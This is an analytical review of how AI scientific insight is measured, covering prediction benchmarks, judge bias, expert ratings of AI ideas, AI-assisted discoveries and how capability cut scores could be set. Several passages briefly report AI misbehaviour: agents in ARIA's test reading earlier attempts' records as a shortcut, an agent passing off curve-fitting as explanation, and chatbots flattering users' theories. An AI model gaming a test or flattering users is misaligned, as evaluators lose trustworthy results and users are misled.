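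The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and a later model could do much better. When they add a new model to the test, the makers plan to replace any finding that its training data might include. This protects against contamination, but the new questions could be easier, which could explain part of a higher score. To compare generations fairly, they would have to run the old models on the new questions too.

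### How much depends on the judges

The makers originally planned to use all three judges. They dropped Gemini 3 Flash after seeing the results, because it scored the Claude models' answers an average of 1.78 points out of 25 higher than the other models' answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the Claude models' answers 0.44 points higher on average, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.31 points lower. Dropping Gemini 3 Flash moves GPT-5.5 from last place to second, while Opus 4.7 comes first either way.

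*The Singularity Gate* treats the 1.78 points as a sign of bias, assuming that a fair judge would give the Claude answers and the others the same average. That would be true only if the two groups were equally good, and the test is meant to find out whether they are. The disagreement shows that the judges apply different standards, but without human experts to compare them with, it doesn't show whose standards are best.

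The instructions to the judges matter even more. An earlier version let them credit generally competent reasoning, while the final version credits only reasoning that anticipates the actual mechanism. On a set of trial answers, this change cut Opus 4.7's mean reasoning mark from 4.60 to 2.70 and lowered the reasoning marks of two other Claude models by about as much, while outcome marks barely changed. For an answer with an outcome mark (O) of 4, lowering the reasoning mark (R) from 4 to 2 halves the score from 64 to 32.

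The stricter instructions are sensible, but another reasonable team could have chosen something in between. The headline scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models marked in the same way. Variation between runs of the same model seems to be a smaller problem. When the makers ran GPT-5.5 twice on part of the test, the two scores were within 1 to 2 points of each other, although that is about as large as the gap between first and second place.

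### What a mean near 17 can hide

Very different sets of answers can produce a score near 17. A model that earned R = 2 and O = 2 on every question would score 16, and one that gave 18 perfect answers and 86 worthless ones would score 17.3.

The two models would raise different concerns. The first would give vague or partly right answers about every finding, which might help a specialist but would leave most of the work undone. The second would have fully predicted 18 findings that overturned an accepted view. If even one of these made some severe harm easier, the model's 86 failures would do little to reduce the danger. Its users would still have to test the answers to find the good ones, which is much easier in software than in biology.

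The published figures show that Opus 4.7 is much closer to the first case. No answer was fully correct, and the mean marks were 2.17 for reasoning and 1.66 for outcome. In the second case, with 18 perfect answers and 86 zeros, both means would be 0.87, and the standard error would be about 3.7 instead of the reported 1.51. But the scores still varied. A standard error of 1.51 over 104 questions implies that individual scores typically differed from the mean by about 15 points, so some answers were probably a good deal better than average.

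The averages also don't show differences between fields. GPT-5.5 scored 25.22 in physics and astronomy but 11.29 in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The physics score is based on only 18 questions. If physics scores vary about as much as scores overall, GPT-5.5's lead there of nearly 8 points over Opus 4.7 is about 1.5 standard errors. In the life sciences, where a dangerous discovery might be more likely, all five models scored within 2 points of one another.

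A count of the answers good enough to act on, broken down by field, would be a better sign of danger than the mean. Even so, almost all the findings counted would be harmless, since the makers did not choose them with harm in mind.

### Does failure rule out discovery?

*The Singularity Gate* defines the singularity as the point at which AI can extend human knowledge better than humans can, and makes the strong claim that failure on the test "falsifies singularity-readiness". It argues that if a model can't predict findings humans have already made, it can't be expected to make new ones.

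This assumes that anyone who can discover something could have predicted it unaided, but scientists often discover things they did not predict. In 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin metal foil and found that a few bounced back, which astonished their supervisor, Ernest Rutherford. By 1911 he had worked out that an atom's positive charge must be concentrated in a tiny nucleus. Rutherford would probably have failed a test in 1908 that asked him to predict that particles would bounce back, but he made the discovery because he could reason about the evidence once he had it.

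The makers could reply that their first rule excludes such cases, because it admits only findings that someone could have derived by reasoning alone. But the people applying the rule already know the answer, and many surprising results look derivable in hindsight. The rule also admits findings that the original researchers confirmed by experiment, as long as someone could have had the idea before the experiment.

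A discoverer also doesn't need to predict other people's discoveries. Suppose a field has 50 important findings within reach and a laboratory makes five of them in a year. Another team could make five different ones, but it would score zero on the test if it anticipated none of the laboratory's five.

The claim is more convincing when limited to breakthroughs that came mainly from reasoning about known facts, such as general relativity. If a model repeatedly failed to anticipate breakthroughs of this kind, that would be some evidence that it could not produce such theories by reasoning alone. It would be little evidence about what a system with access to a laboratory could discover.

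The manuscript also sets no pass mark and reports no results from human experts, so it isn't clear whether 17.75 counts as a failure. That score would be extraordinary if the leading specialist in each subfield would have averaged 5, but poor if they would have averaged 60. Researchers could find out by giving specialists the questions after a journal has accepted a paper but before anyone outside the project has seen it. Without such a comparison, a score of 17.75 can't show that a model is far from making discoveries.

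### Forecasting papers and experiments

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separated several kinds of prediction that the Singularity Gate combines in one score. It turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions. Some asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, and others asked which of four methods would achieve it, how the model would achieve it, or when it would become public.

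When tested on advances after its training cutoff, GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The methods it proposed itself scored an average of 5.04 out of 10. But it correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The other five models scored between 45.3 and 52.6 per cent on the same task.

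One example helps explain the low figure. GPT-5.4 had to say whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a particular type of drug improves pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening certain side effects. It answered no, reasoning that such a specific result was unlikely to appear by then. It also answered yes to an altered version in which the drug brought no such improvement. Both answers were wrong, but the reasoning behind the first was sound, since most highly specific claims about future research don't come true. A test built from claims that did come true penalises this caution.

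The models also tended to predict dates that were too late. Wu and colleagues treat this as a systematic bias, but part of it probably comes from how they selected the questions. Suppose an advance is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 60 months, so a forecaster's best guess is month 30. If the test includes only advances that arrived in the first seven months, that guess will be more than two years late on average. The test of GPT-5.4 had much the same problem, because the model's cutoff was August 2025 and the collection ended seven months later. The median error was 6.5 months.

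The models' proposals give another reason to doubt that a model must be unable to make discoveries if it fails to predict them. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the average score for novelty rose from 2.4 to 4.9 out of 10 and the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the score for matching the method that scientists actually used rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Some of the proposals that didn't match may be bad ideas, but others could be workable methods that nobody has tried, and a prediction test counts both as misses.

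Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human participants on 100 advances in AI research. The participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o. They chose the right method 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 per cent for the model. These results show that the questions were not impossible to answer. But GPT-4o was the oldest OpenAI model in the study, and the participants answered after many of the advances had become public. They were supposed to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the news.

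Scale AI's *SciPredict* asks a model to predict the results of real experiments. Experts took 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from papers that appeared after March 2025 and described how each was set up, leaving out the results. This tests only the ability to predict an outcome after somebody else has chosen the question and designed the experiment.

On a leaderboard of models released by the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 25.27 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 14.65 per cent. Some of the tasks are multiple choice, so a model would get a few right by guessing. The fixed date is also a weakness, because a model such as GPT-5.4, which has a training cutoff of August 2025, could have learned some of the answers.

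Models did better when experts supplied relevant background knowledge, but often did worse when the models wrote the background themselves. Scale AI also asked the models to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The ratings did not consistently match the models' accuracy, so a user could not rely on them to decide which experiments to skip.

The paper *SciPredict* suggests that AI could become substantially better than people at predicting the results of experiments. If people are poor at such predictions, that counts against the Singularity Gate's argument, because human scientists make discoveries anyway.

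Tests of this kind quickly become outdated. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* by automating the writing and marking of questions. Every month, their system collects abstracts from leading biology journals, and a language model turns each one into a question and an answer. AI judges discard poor questions and mark the tested models' answers from 1 to 5. Three human experts checked a sample, and the AI judges' assessments were close enough to theirs to pass a statistical test for replacing human markers.

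Yang and colleagues found that even models with a good knowledge of basic biology did poorly at predicting new findings. A common mistake was giving a generic mechanism instead of the specific one the researchers had found. Automation makes it practical to test each model only on findings newer than it is, but most papers in leading journals are ordinary science. A high score would therefore show skill at predicting biology's next steps, few of which change the field's framework.

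### Experiments in invented worlds

Tests based on real findings always carry some risk of leaks, and a model that can't experiment may fail them for the same reason Rutherford would have. Tests set in invented worlds avoid both problems. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes one such test by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research. Its staff built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five laws that don't hold on Earth. A system called Albert explores them with three to six simulated instruments. It uses copies of a language model for different roles, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing the next experiment and carrying it out. Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

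Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world when running on GPT-5.5, but only two when running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every relationship with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. With either model, it found at most three of the five laws in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds. Which model did best depended on the world, which is a reason to doubt that a single number can summarise the ability.

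ARIA's scoring is generous. It counts the best of three attempts and does not penalise wrong laws, so a system could do well by submitting dozens of guesses. In early runs, some agents also tried to take a shortcut by reading the records of previous attempts, and the staff had to isolate each run.

ARIA's test isolates the ability to design experiments and infer rules from them, which the prediction tests don't measure. It is still much simpler than real science because the worlds are fully observable and each is guaranteed to contain a handful of discoverable laws. Physicists before Einstein had no such guarantee, and they had good evidence for the theory he replaced. ARIA also warns that if AI models help to write the worlds, the hidden laws may be easy for models to guess.

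Some people already draw large conclusions from this kind of test. In *Import AI 469*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses DiG-bench, in which models have to make discoveries in games. He reports that models have a 20 per cent success rate on the seventh tier, where individual people have reached 100 per cent. He guesses that models will match humans by the middle of 2027 and expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, to begin in earnest then.

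Clark may be right about both dates, but the second doesn't follow from the first. To connect them, someone would have to show that models which do better in the games also make more progress on real problems in AI research.

### Prediction and understanding in EurekaBench

A model can predict data well without understanding why the predictions work. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating patterns without knowing what held the planets in their orbits. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure prediction and understanding separately. With ten scientists, they prepared 26 partly solved research problems in neuroscience, astrophysics, geophysics, plasma physics, computer science and chemistry. In one problem, an AI agent receives puzzling observations of an Antarctic ice shelf and runs simulations to work out how the ice flows.

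The agent has four hours and up to 1,000 steps to submit an explanation and a program that makes predictions from it. Geng and colleagues run the program on new data to measure its predictive accuracy. Two AI judges then check whether the explanation violates basic assumptions of the field and count how many of 306 scientific insights someone could derive from it. For the ice shelf, one insight is why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

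The leading agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists' published solutions but scored far lower on insight. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 47.4 per cent for predictive accuracy, compared with 48.8 for the human solutions. On insight, Fable scored 42.4 per cent and Astra 29.4, compared with 69.7 for the human solutions. Astra's explanations violated a basic assumption in 10 of the 26 problems, and every other agent's did so in at least 15.

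On a problem about how worms search for food, one agent adjusted the connection strengths between nerve cells until its model matched the target behaviour, then presented the result as an explanation. On a fusion reactor problem, Fable noticed that a result might be an artefact of the simulation but did not run the experiment that would have settled it. These are failures of scientific method more than of imagination, and better training might correct them.

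The human advantage on insights is probably smaller than it looks. Geng and colleagues drew many of the insight questions from the human scientists' own findings, which favored the human solutions. An agent that discovered something different but equally valuable would get no credit for it. The human solutions also represent the current state of research on each problem, whereas the agents had four hours.

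Other features of the test favour the agents. The judges can run further simulations to see what follows from an explanation, and so do some of the thinking themselves. When Geng and colleagues took the simulator away from the judges, Fable's insight score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 per cent. The scientists who reviewed some of the work also thought the judges had been too generous. A fusion expert considered Fable's submission the best they had seen on the reactor problem, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. The agents could also search the web, and although the testers blocked the original studies, some models may have been trained on them.

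### Whether the rankings agree

If these tests all measure insight, they should rank models similarly, and similar rankings would be convergent evidence that they do. But few models have taken more than one of the tests, and the Singularity Gate and EurekaBench have no models in common. SciPredict and the study by Wu and colleagues both include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Sonnet scored higher than Llama on SciPredict (22.55 to 18.19 per cent) and at choosing the right method in the other study (69.9 to 43.4 per cent). With only two models, though, even unrelated tests would have an even chance of agreeing.

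Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In the study by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.3 was the worst of the six models at choosing methods but the best at predicting dates. GPT-5.4 was the best at choosing methods but did much worse than Llama on dates. The selection of early advances may explain some of this, because it favors any model that guesses early. Even so, "scientific forecasting" seems to cover abilities that don't reliably occur together, so a combined score would depend on how much weight each one received.

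By contrast, the two EurekaBench measures, prediction and insight, rank the seven agents in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, even though the tasks differ and agents are much further behind the human solutions on insight. This is what we would expect if both scores mostly reflected general capability. Astra is the clearest exception, since it ties for first place on prediction but comes third on insight, 13 points behind Fable. To find out whether that gap reflects a real difference in insight, researchers would have to check whether it recurs on new problems with different judges.

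## Expert ratings of AI ideas and the record of real discoveries

When a test scores a model's idea by comparing it with a published finding, a good idea that nobody has published gets no credit. Experts can, at least in principle, judge such an idea on its merits. The best-known attempt to collect their judgments used a model from June 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but its sequel is still the best evidence of how far such judgments can be trusted.

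### Ratings before and after the work was done

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one proposal each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics. For each topic, it searched the literature, generated 4,000 rough ideas, discarded duplicates and ranked the 200 or so that remained. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews.

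The reviewers gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This gap was statistically significant in three tests. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 to 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the overall scores were close.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and the writers on average ranked theirs in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed often. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group put at the top and bottom. The groups agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and 71.9 per cent in the same check on conference papers about language models. Overall scores rose with novelty (a correlation of 0.73) but were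 barely related to feasibility (0.10), so a novel idea could score well even if it was unlikely to work.

For the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the central method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work before each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

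| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. The sequel shows that the agent's advantage disappeared, but not whether the human ideas were better.

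The fall in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. But the second group of reviewers could see the results, and they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements that the first group had mostly overlooked. Six of the AI ideas also called for human raters, and the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. This hurt the AI ideas, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

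The early ratings were mostly poor predictors of the later ones, which is the most worrying result for anyone hoping to use expert ratings as an insight score. The AI ideas that seemed most exciting at first even tended to be less exciting once someone had tried them. The ideas were also all about prompting, which takes few resources to study. A better prompting method is normal science in Kuhn's sense, so even an idea that kept its high rating would not have been a paradigm shift.

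Blind reviewers may also miss copying, because they assume that a proposal is honest. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) describes a study in which experts were told to presume plagiarism and search for it in 50 AI-written research documents, including four proposals from the 2024 study. Automatic tools, including a commercial plagiarism checker, were inadequate for detecting it. A high novelty rating may therefore mean only that the reviewer hadn't read the paper the idea came from.

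### What newer models have done

Nobody seems to have repeated either study with newer models. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) found no later results for either. Several recent studies are similar, but each differs from these two in an important way.

*AInstein* reports a comparison in which 20 AI researchers saw pairs of solutions to the same research problem, one from a model and one from a published paper. They preferred the models' solutions for originality and showed no significant preference on feasibility. This agrees with the 2024 result but has the same weakness, since the experts judged descriptions of the models' methods and not the results of using them.

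Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons from 105 computer scientists. In each one, a scientist chose between proposals from two AI systems that had received the same reading list. Leaving out half the researchers hardly changed the resulting ranking (a rank correlation of 0.98). But the ranking compares AI systems only with each other, and it measures which proposals experts prefer, which may not be the ones that work.

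The harness also made a large difference. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,099.5 points by itself and 1,276.5 when it ran inside an agent called AI-Researcher. On the usual interpretation of such ratings, the model with AI-Researcher would win about 73 per cent of its contests against the model alone. With each of the other four agents, the model scored lower than it did by itself.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about AI ideas than the 2024 study. Six models used only literature from before 2026 to write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The researchers then compared the proposals with human papers published from January to August 2026. They divided each document into its problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and counted the matches, giving more weight to rarer ones. Human papers don't match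 one another very often either, so the researchers used the level of matching among them as the baseline. The models reached only about 18 per cent of that level. Their proposals were far more likely to match a paper's problem or motivation than its approach or plan.

A proposal that replaced a field's framework would match very little, so a low score might be a sign of originality. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI proposals and human papers blind. The experts rated the AI proposals below the papers, especially on expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that shared no idea with a human paper. This comparison is harsher than the one in 2024 because the human work was finished papers instead of proposals written within ten days. Some of the models were light versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may not hold for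 the strongest systems.

The matching score is hard to interpret. When agents working on machine-learning systems could read one another's work, Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) scored 5.95 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) scored 2.32 per cent, compared with a human level of 13.56 per cent. Either the newer model has worse judgment or the score partly measures how conventional a proposal is.

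AI systems can now carry out ideas as well as propose them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a computing budget and the same starting points as two human teams preparing conference papers. The agent did a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers because neither made substantive progress. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the two projects. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that turning an idea into a result was still difficult for leading models in mid-2026.

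### Why a chatbot's praise is weaker evidence

Language models were poor judges of ideas in 2024. The best one that Si and colleagues tested agreed with human reviewers 53.3 per cent of the time. The automatic reviewer from a system called the AI Scientist agreed 43.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Newer judges seem better. In *Ideation Arena*, the best of 14 judges matched expert preferences on overall quality 72.56 per cent of the time, although this measure differs from the one Si and colleagues used, and the judges had particular trouble with feasibility.

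Those judges were at least seeing each idea for the first time. A chatbot that has spent weeks helping someone develop a theory is in a worse position to judge it, because chatbots tend to agree with their users and it has probably already praised the theory many times. Some users leave such conversations convinced that they have overturned a science.

Such a user can begin by showing the theory to another company's model, in a new conversation, and asking for a critical assessment. It helps to decide beforehand which answers would count against the theory, since people easily dismiss answers they don't like. A stronger check is to derive a numerical prediction that rival theories don't make, publish it, and then run the experiment. These steps quickly expose bad mistakes, such as an equation that adds quantities measured in different units.

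However, the checks are too strict as a definition of science. Darwin mainly explained observations that people had already made, and astronomers often survey the sky without a hypothesis. One could reply that people misled by a chatbot would readily claim that their theory is also an exception. That is a good reason to keep the checks strict for screening, as long as nobody treats a theory that fails them as worthless.

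The second chatbot can also be wrong. Its arguments matter more than its verdict, and asking it to find earlier work on the idea is more useful than asking whether the idea is new, because the latter question encourages it to say yes. Even a correct and original idea may not solve a problem that anyone in the field cares about. A favourable answer can show at most that the theory has no obvious flaw, so a chatbot's rating of a breakthrough shouldn't count as an insight score.

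### Problems that AI systems have solved

Solved problems are a better criterion than ratings because a proof is right or wrong whatever a reviewer thinks of it. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) gives two examples from mathematics. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a combinatorics problem he had been working on for several weeks. The model took a few hours and about thirty attempts. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

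METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists other discoveries. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that certain maps built from polynomials can always be reversed by another polynomial map. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled one of the hundred open problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list. OpenAI's Astra answered half of another problem on that list by constructing a "non-sofic" group, a kind of mathematical object whose existence had been in doubt.

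All of these results settled questions that people had already posed. They were checked to varying degrees. Knuth wrote up the solution to his own problem, and OpenAI published its disproof of Erdős's conjecture with comments by the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Noga Alon. Green had not yet marked either of his problems as solved when METR wrote its note.

Lists of successes reveal little about how often models fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems on a fixed budget, or about 3 per cent. The reported total across all attempts was 5. A news story about any one of those solutions would give a very different impression of the model. The difference between 2 and 5 also shows that a count of discoveries depends on how much effort goes into looking for them.

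In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a theorem is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the one in the manuscript.

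Outside mathematics, it can be hard to establish even who made a discovery. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The enzymes may be real and important whoever is right, but if Claude got the main idea from the researchers, the discovery is evidence of their insight. Only a full record of what they told Claude could show whether it did.

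People can contribute a great deal without telling a model how to solve a problem. METR quotes an account in which an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. He left the mathematical choices to Claude, which produced a related result but did not resolve the hypothesis. METR warns that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

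### Has discovery sped up?

METR tried to avoid arguments about credit by measuring the total rate of discovery. Its note plots public records for several fields, whether or not the discoverers mentioned AI, and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. This method includes discoveries people made with AI's help as well as those AI made alone. But a change of slope can have other causes. METR also says that AI agents collected and analysed the data, so mistakes probably remain.

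The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws. Developers of cURL, a widely used data transfer program, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by 24 June. Fifteen of the 36 showed some sign of AI involvement, but for 14 of those the only sign was that the finder worked for an AI security company. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. METR could corroborate that AI found 18 of the 39. Disclosures of more serious flaws generally rose less.

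Mathematics probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. New combinatorics papers on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. That may be as much because papers became easier to write as because the mathematics improved. Solutions to Erdős problems have become more frequent, but the rise began in 2024 and METR can't explain why. The dates are also unreliable. On five older lists of famous problems, METR counted three solutions in 2026 that involved AI, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

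METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, which means making a known process faster or more efficient. It looked at seven records, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in pace. A language model is credited in only one accepted change to Stockfish, and that change made the program 0.6 per cent faster.

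This is puzzling because a computer can score every attempt at optimisation, which ought to suit AI. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model had beaten the best known results on all five problems they tried, at little cost. METR suggests that companies may be spending more on finding security flaws, or that models may be better suited to that work. It also suggests that laboratories may be keeping their best optimisations secret, and that some of the records may be poor. If spending is the main reason, a count of discoveries measures budgets as well as ability, and two equally capable models could have very different counts.

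### Whether AI has changed a framework

Jeannot doubts that current systems can produce a paradigm shift. He accepts that they solve hard problems but argues that they recombine what they have learned. He contrasts this with special relativity, which required abandoning ideas that everyone held. He worries that AI will flood science with incremental results and make paradigm shifts rarer.

Jedlička (2026) gives AI more credit in *Quo Vadis?*, arguing that it is already a significant participant in discovery and that the scientist's role can shrink to setting the aim, prompting the system and supervising it. In his view, people no longer necessarily make the main creative contribution. The two positions are compatible, because a system could supply every idea in a project that leaves the field's framework unchanged.

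The strongest evidence against Jeannot comes from mathematics. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture joined two areas that specialists had kept apart for decades. The non-sofic group, if the construction is right, gives mathematicians an example they had been unable to find. Either result could eventually change how people think about its subject. For now, the disproof looks like a brilliant case of what Boden calls combinational creativity, and the group settles a question as mathematicians had already framed it.

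More solutions of the same kind wouldn't settle the dispute. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would answer about 99 per cent of current mathematical questions by the end of the year. Even if he had been right, those answers would still have been normal science. Labelling AI systems doesn't help much either. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies some under "paradigm-shift exploration", but the category covers systems that search for new concepts and directions, whether or not they find any.

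None of these results has yet replaced a field's framework, so AI still seems to have produced no paradigm-changing discovery. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because most of the results are less than a year old and few human discoveries changed a framework that quickly.

### What a record of discoveries can validate

A record of discoveries can support the claim that a model does productive research only if it includes the failures, the computing budget, the help people gave and who checked each result. Epoch's test of 68 problems comes closer to this than a list of announcements does. If models with higher insight scores solved more problems under the same conditions, that would be evidence that the scores predict research success, though general capability could explain both the scores and the solutions.

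Whether an AI system is dangerous is a separate question from whether it can produce paradigm-shifting insight. Of the three fields METR compared, the search for security flaws accelerated most. It is also the most directly useful for causing harm and the least like a scientific revolution.

Even a count of security flaws doesn't measure harm, because defenders can fix a flaw once someone reports it. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. The number of reported flaws grew by 45 per cent from the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by 10 per cent. Attackers can start using a flaw long after it becomes public, so the second figure may still rise.

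The public record is least complete for the discoveries that might matter most for safety. A company that finds a much better way to train AI has commercial reasons to keep it secret, and at least one developer has limited how much its public model will help with such work. AI research could therefore speed up inside a company without outsiders seeing it. The companies' thresholds for research speed are meant to detect this, but they depend on measurements that only the companies can make.

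## What it would take to turn an insight score into a threshold

Suppose researchers have built a valid test of paradigm-shifting insight, so that a model scoring 18 has more of it than a model scoring 9. To use 18 as a threshold, a regulator would still have to name the harm the threshold guards against and justify choosing that score. The regulator would also have to estimate how often the threshold would misclassify models, leave room for progress between tests, and say what a developer must do when a model reaches it.

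### How examiners set a pass mark

Schools and licensing bodies have set cut scores for decades. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, explain that the experts who set them turn a policy decision into a point on a scale, which creates a boundary rather than locating an existing one. They quote Kane, who distinguishes the "performance standard", the lowest level that is adequate for some purpose, from the "passing score", the mark that represents it. For an AI system, the capability threshold is the performance standard and the cut score is the passing score. If a regulator announced a cut score of 18 without describing what a model at the threshold can do, it would have set a passing score without a performance standard.

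In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie advise officials to first write down which decision the score will inform, how people make that decision now, and why a cut score would improve it. Experts then describe what someone at each level can do. A panel, ideally of 10 to 15 people, proposes a provisional cut score. Officials may move it, for instance if they think failing a good candidate is worse than passing a poor one. After a round of testing, they check whether the results make sense.

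Panels often set the provisional cut by the Angoff method, described in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*. Each judge imagines a borderline candidate and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages. If the averages for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the cut is 1.8 out of 3, or 60 per cent. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams* (Yim and Shin, 2020), 16 nursing professors did this for two mock versions of Korea's nursing exam. Their cuts were 74.4 and 76.8, so a candidate with 70 would fail under either one but pass under the customary cut of 60 per cent.

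Nursing professors have taught plenty of borderline students, but a panel for an insight test would have to imagine a model with just enough insight to be dangerous, and nobody has ever identified one. Another method compares the marks of candidates already known to be competent with those of candidates known not to be. It has the same problem, because it needs models that other evidence has shown to be dangerous.

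*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* points out that even ordinary exams have no "gold standard" for a cut score, and that the result depends on the method and the panel. The professional standards that Cizek and colleagues quote therefore ask test makers to document how they chose the cut, report the measurement error near it and, where feasible, base the cut on data relating scores to an outside criterion. They also advise against relying on a single test score for any decision with a major impact on a student.

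### From a tolerable risk to a cut

A regulator could start from the amount of risk that society will tolerate instead of imagining a borderline model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. One might require that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage rise by no more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead uses a specified ability as a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

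Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a particular attack. The attack requires a new idea, which the model might supply. If it does, there is a 10 per cent chance that the idea reaches someone who wants to use it, a 5 per cent chance that this person has the skill and materials, and a 50 per cent chance that defences fail. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025. The regulator can therefore tolerate at most a 0.0001 / 0.0025, or 4 per cent, chance that the model produces the idea within a year.

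If the likely attackers were experts with a 50 per cent chance of having the skill and materials, the tolerable chance would fall to 0.4 per cent. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one setting but not in another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises companies for often setting thresholds without specifying whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. It proposes calculating risk with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain events in which new evidence about one event is used to update the probabilities of them all.

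The regulator would still have to find the insight score at which a model's yearly chance of producing the idea reaches 4 per cent. No study has linked an insight score to such a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, and an insight score would be less direct because it would be a proxy for the capability.

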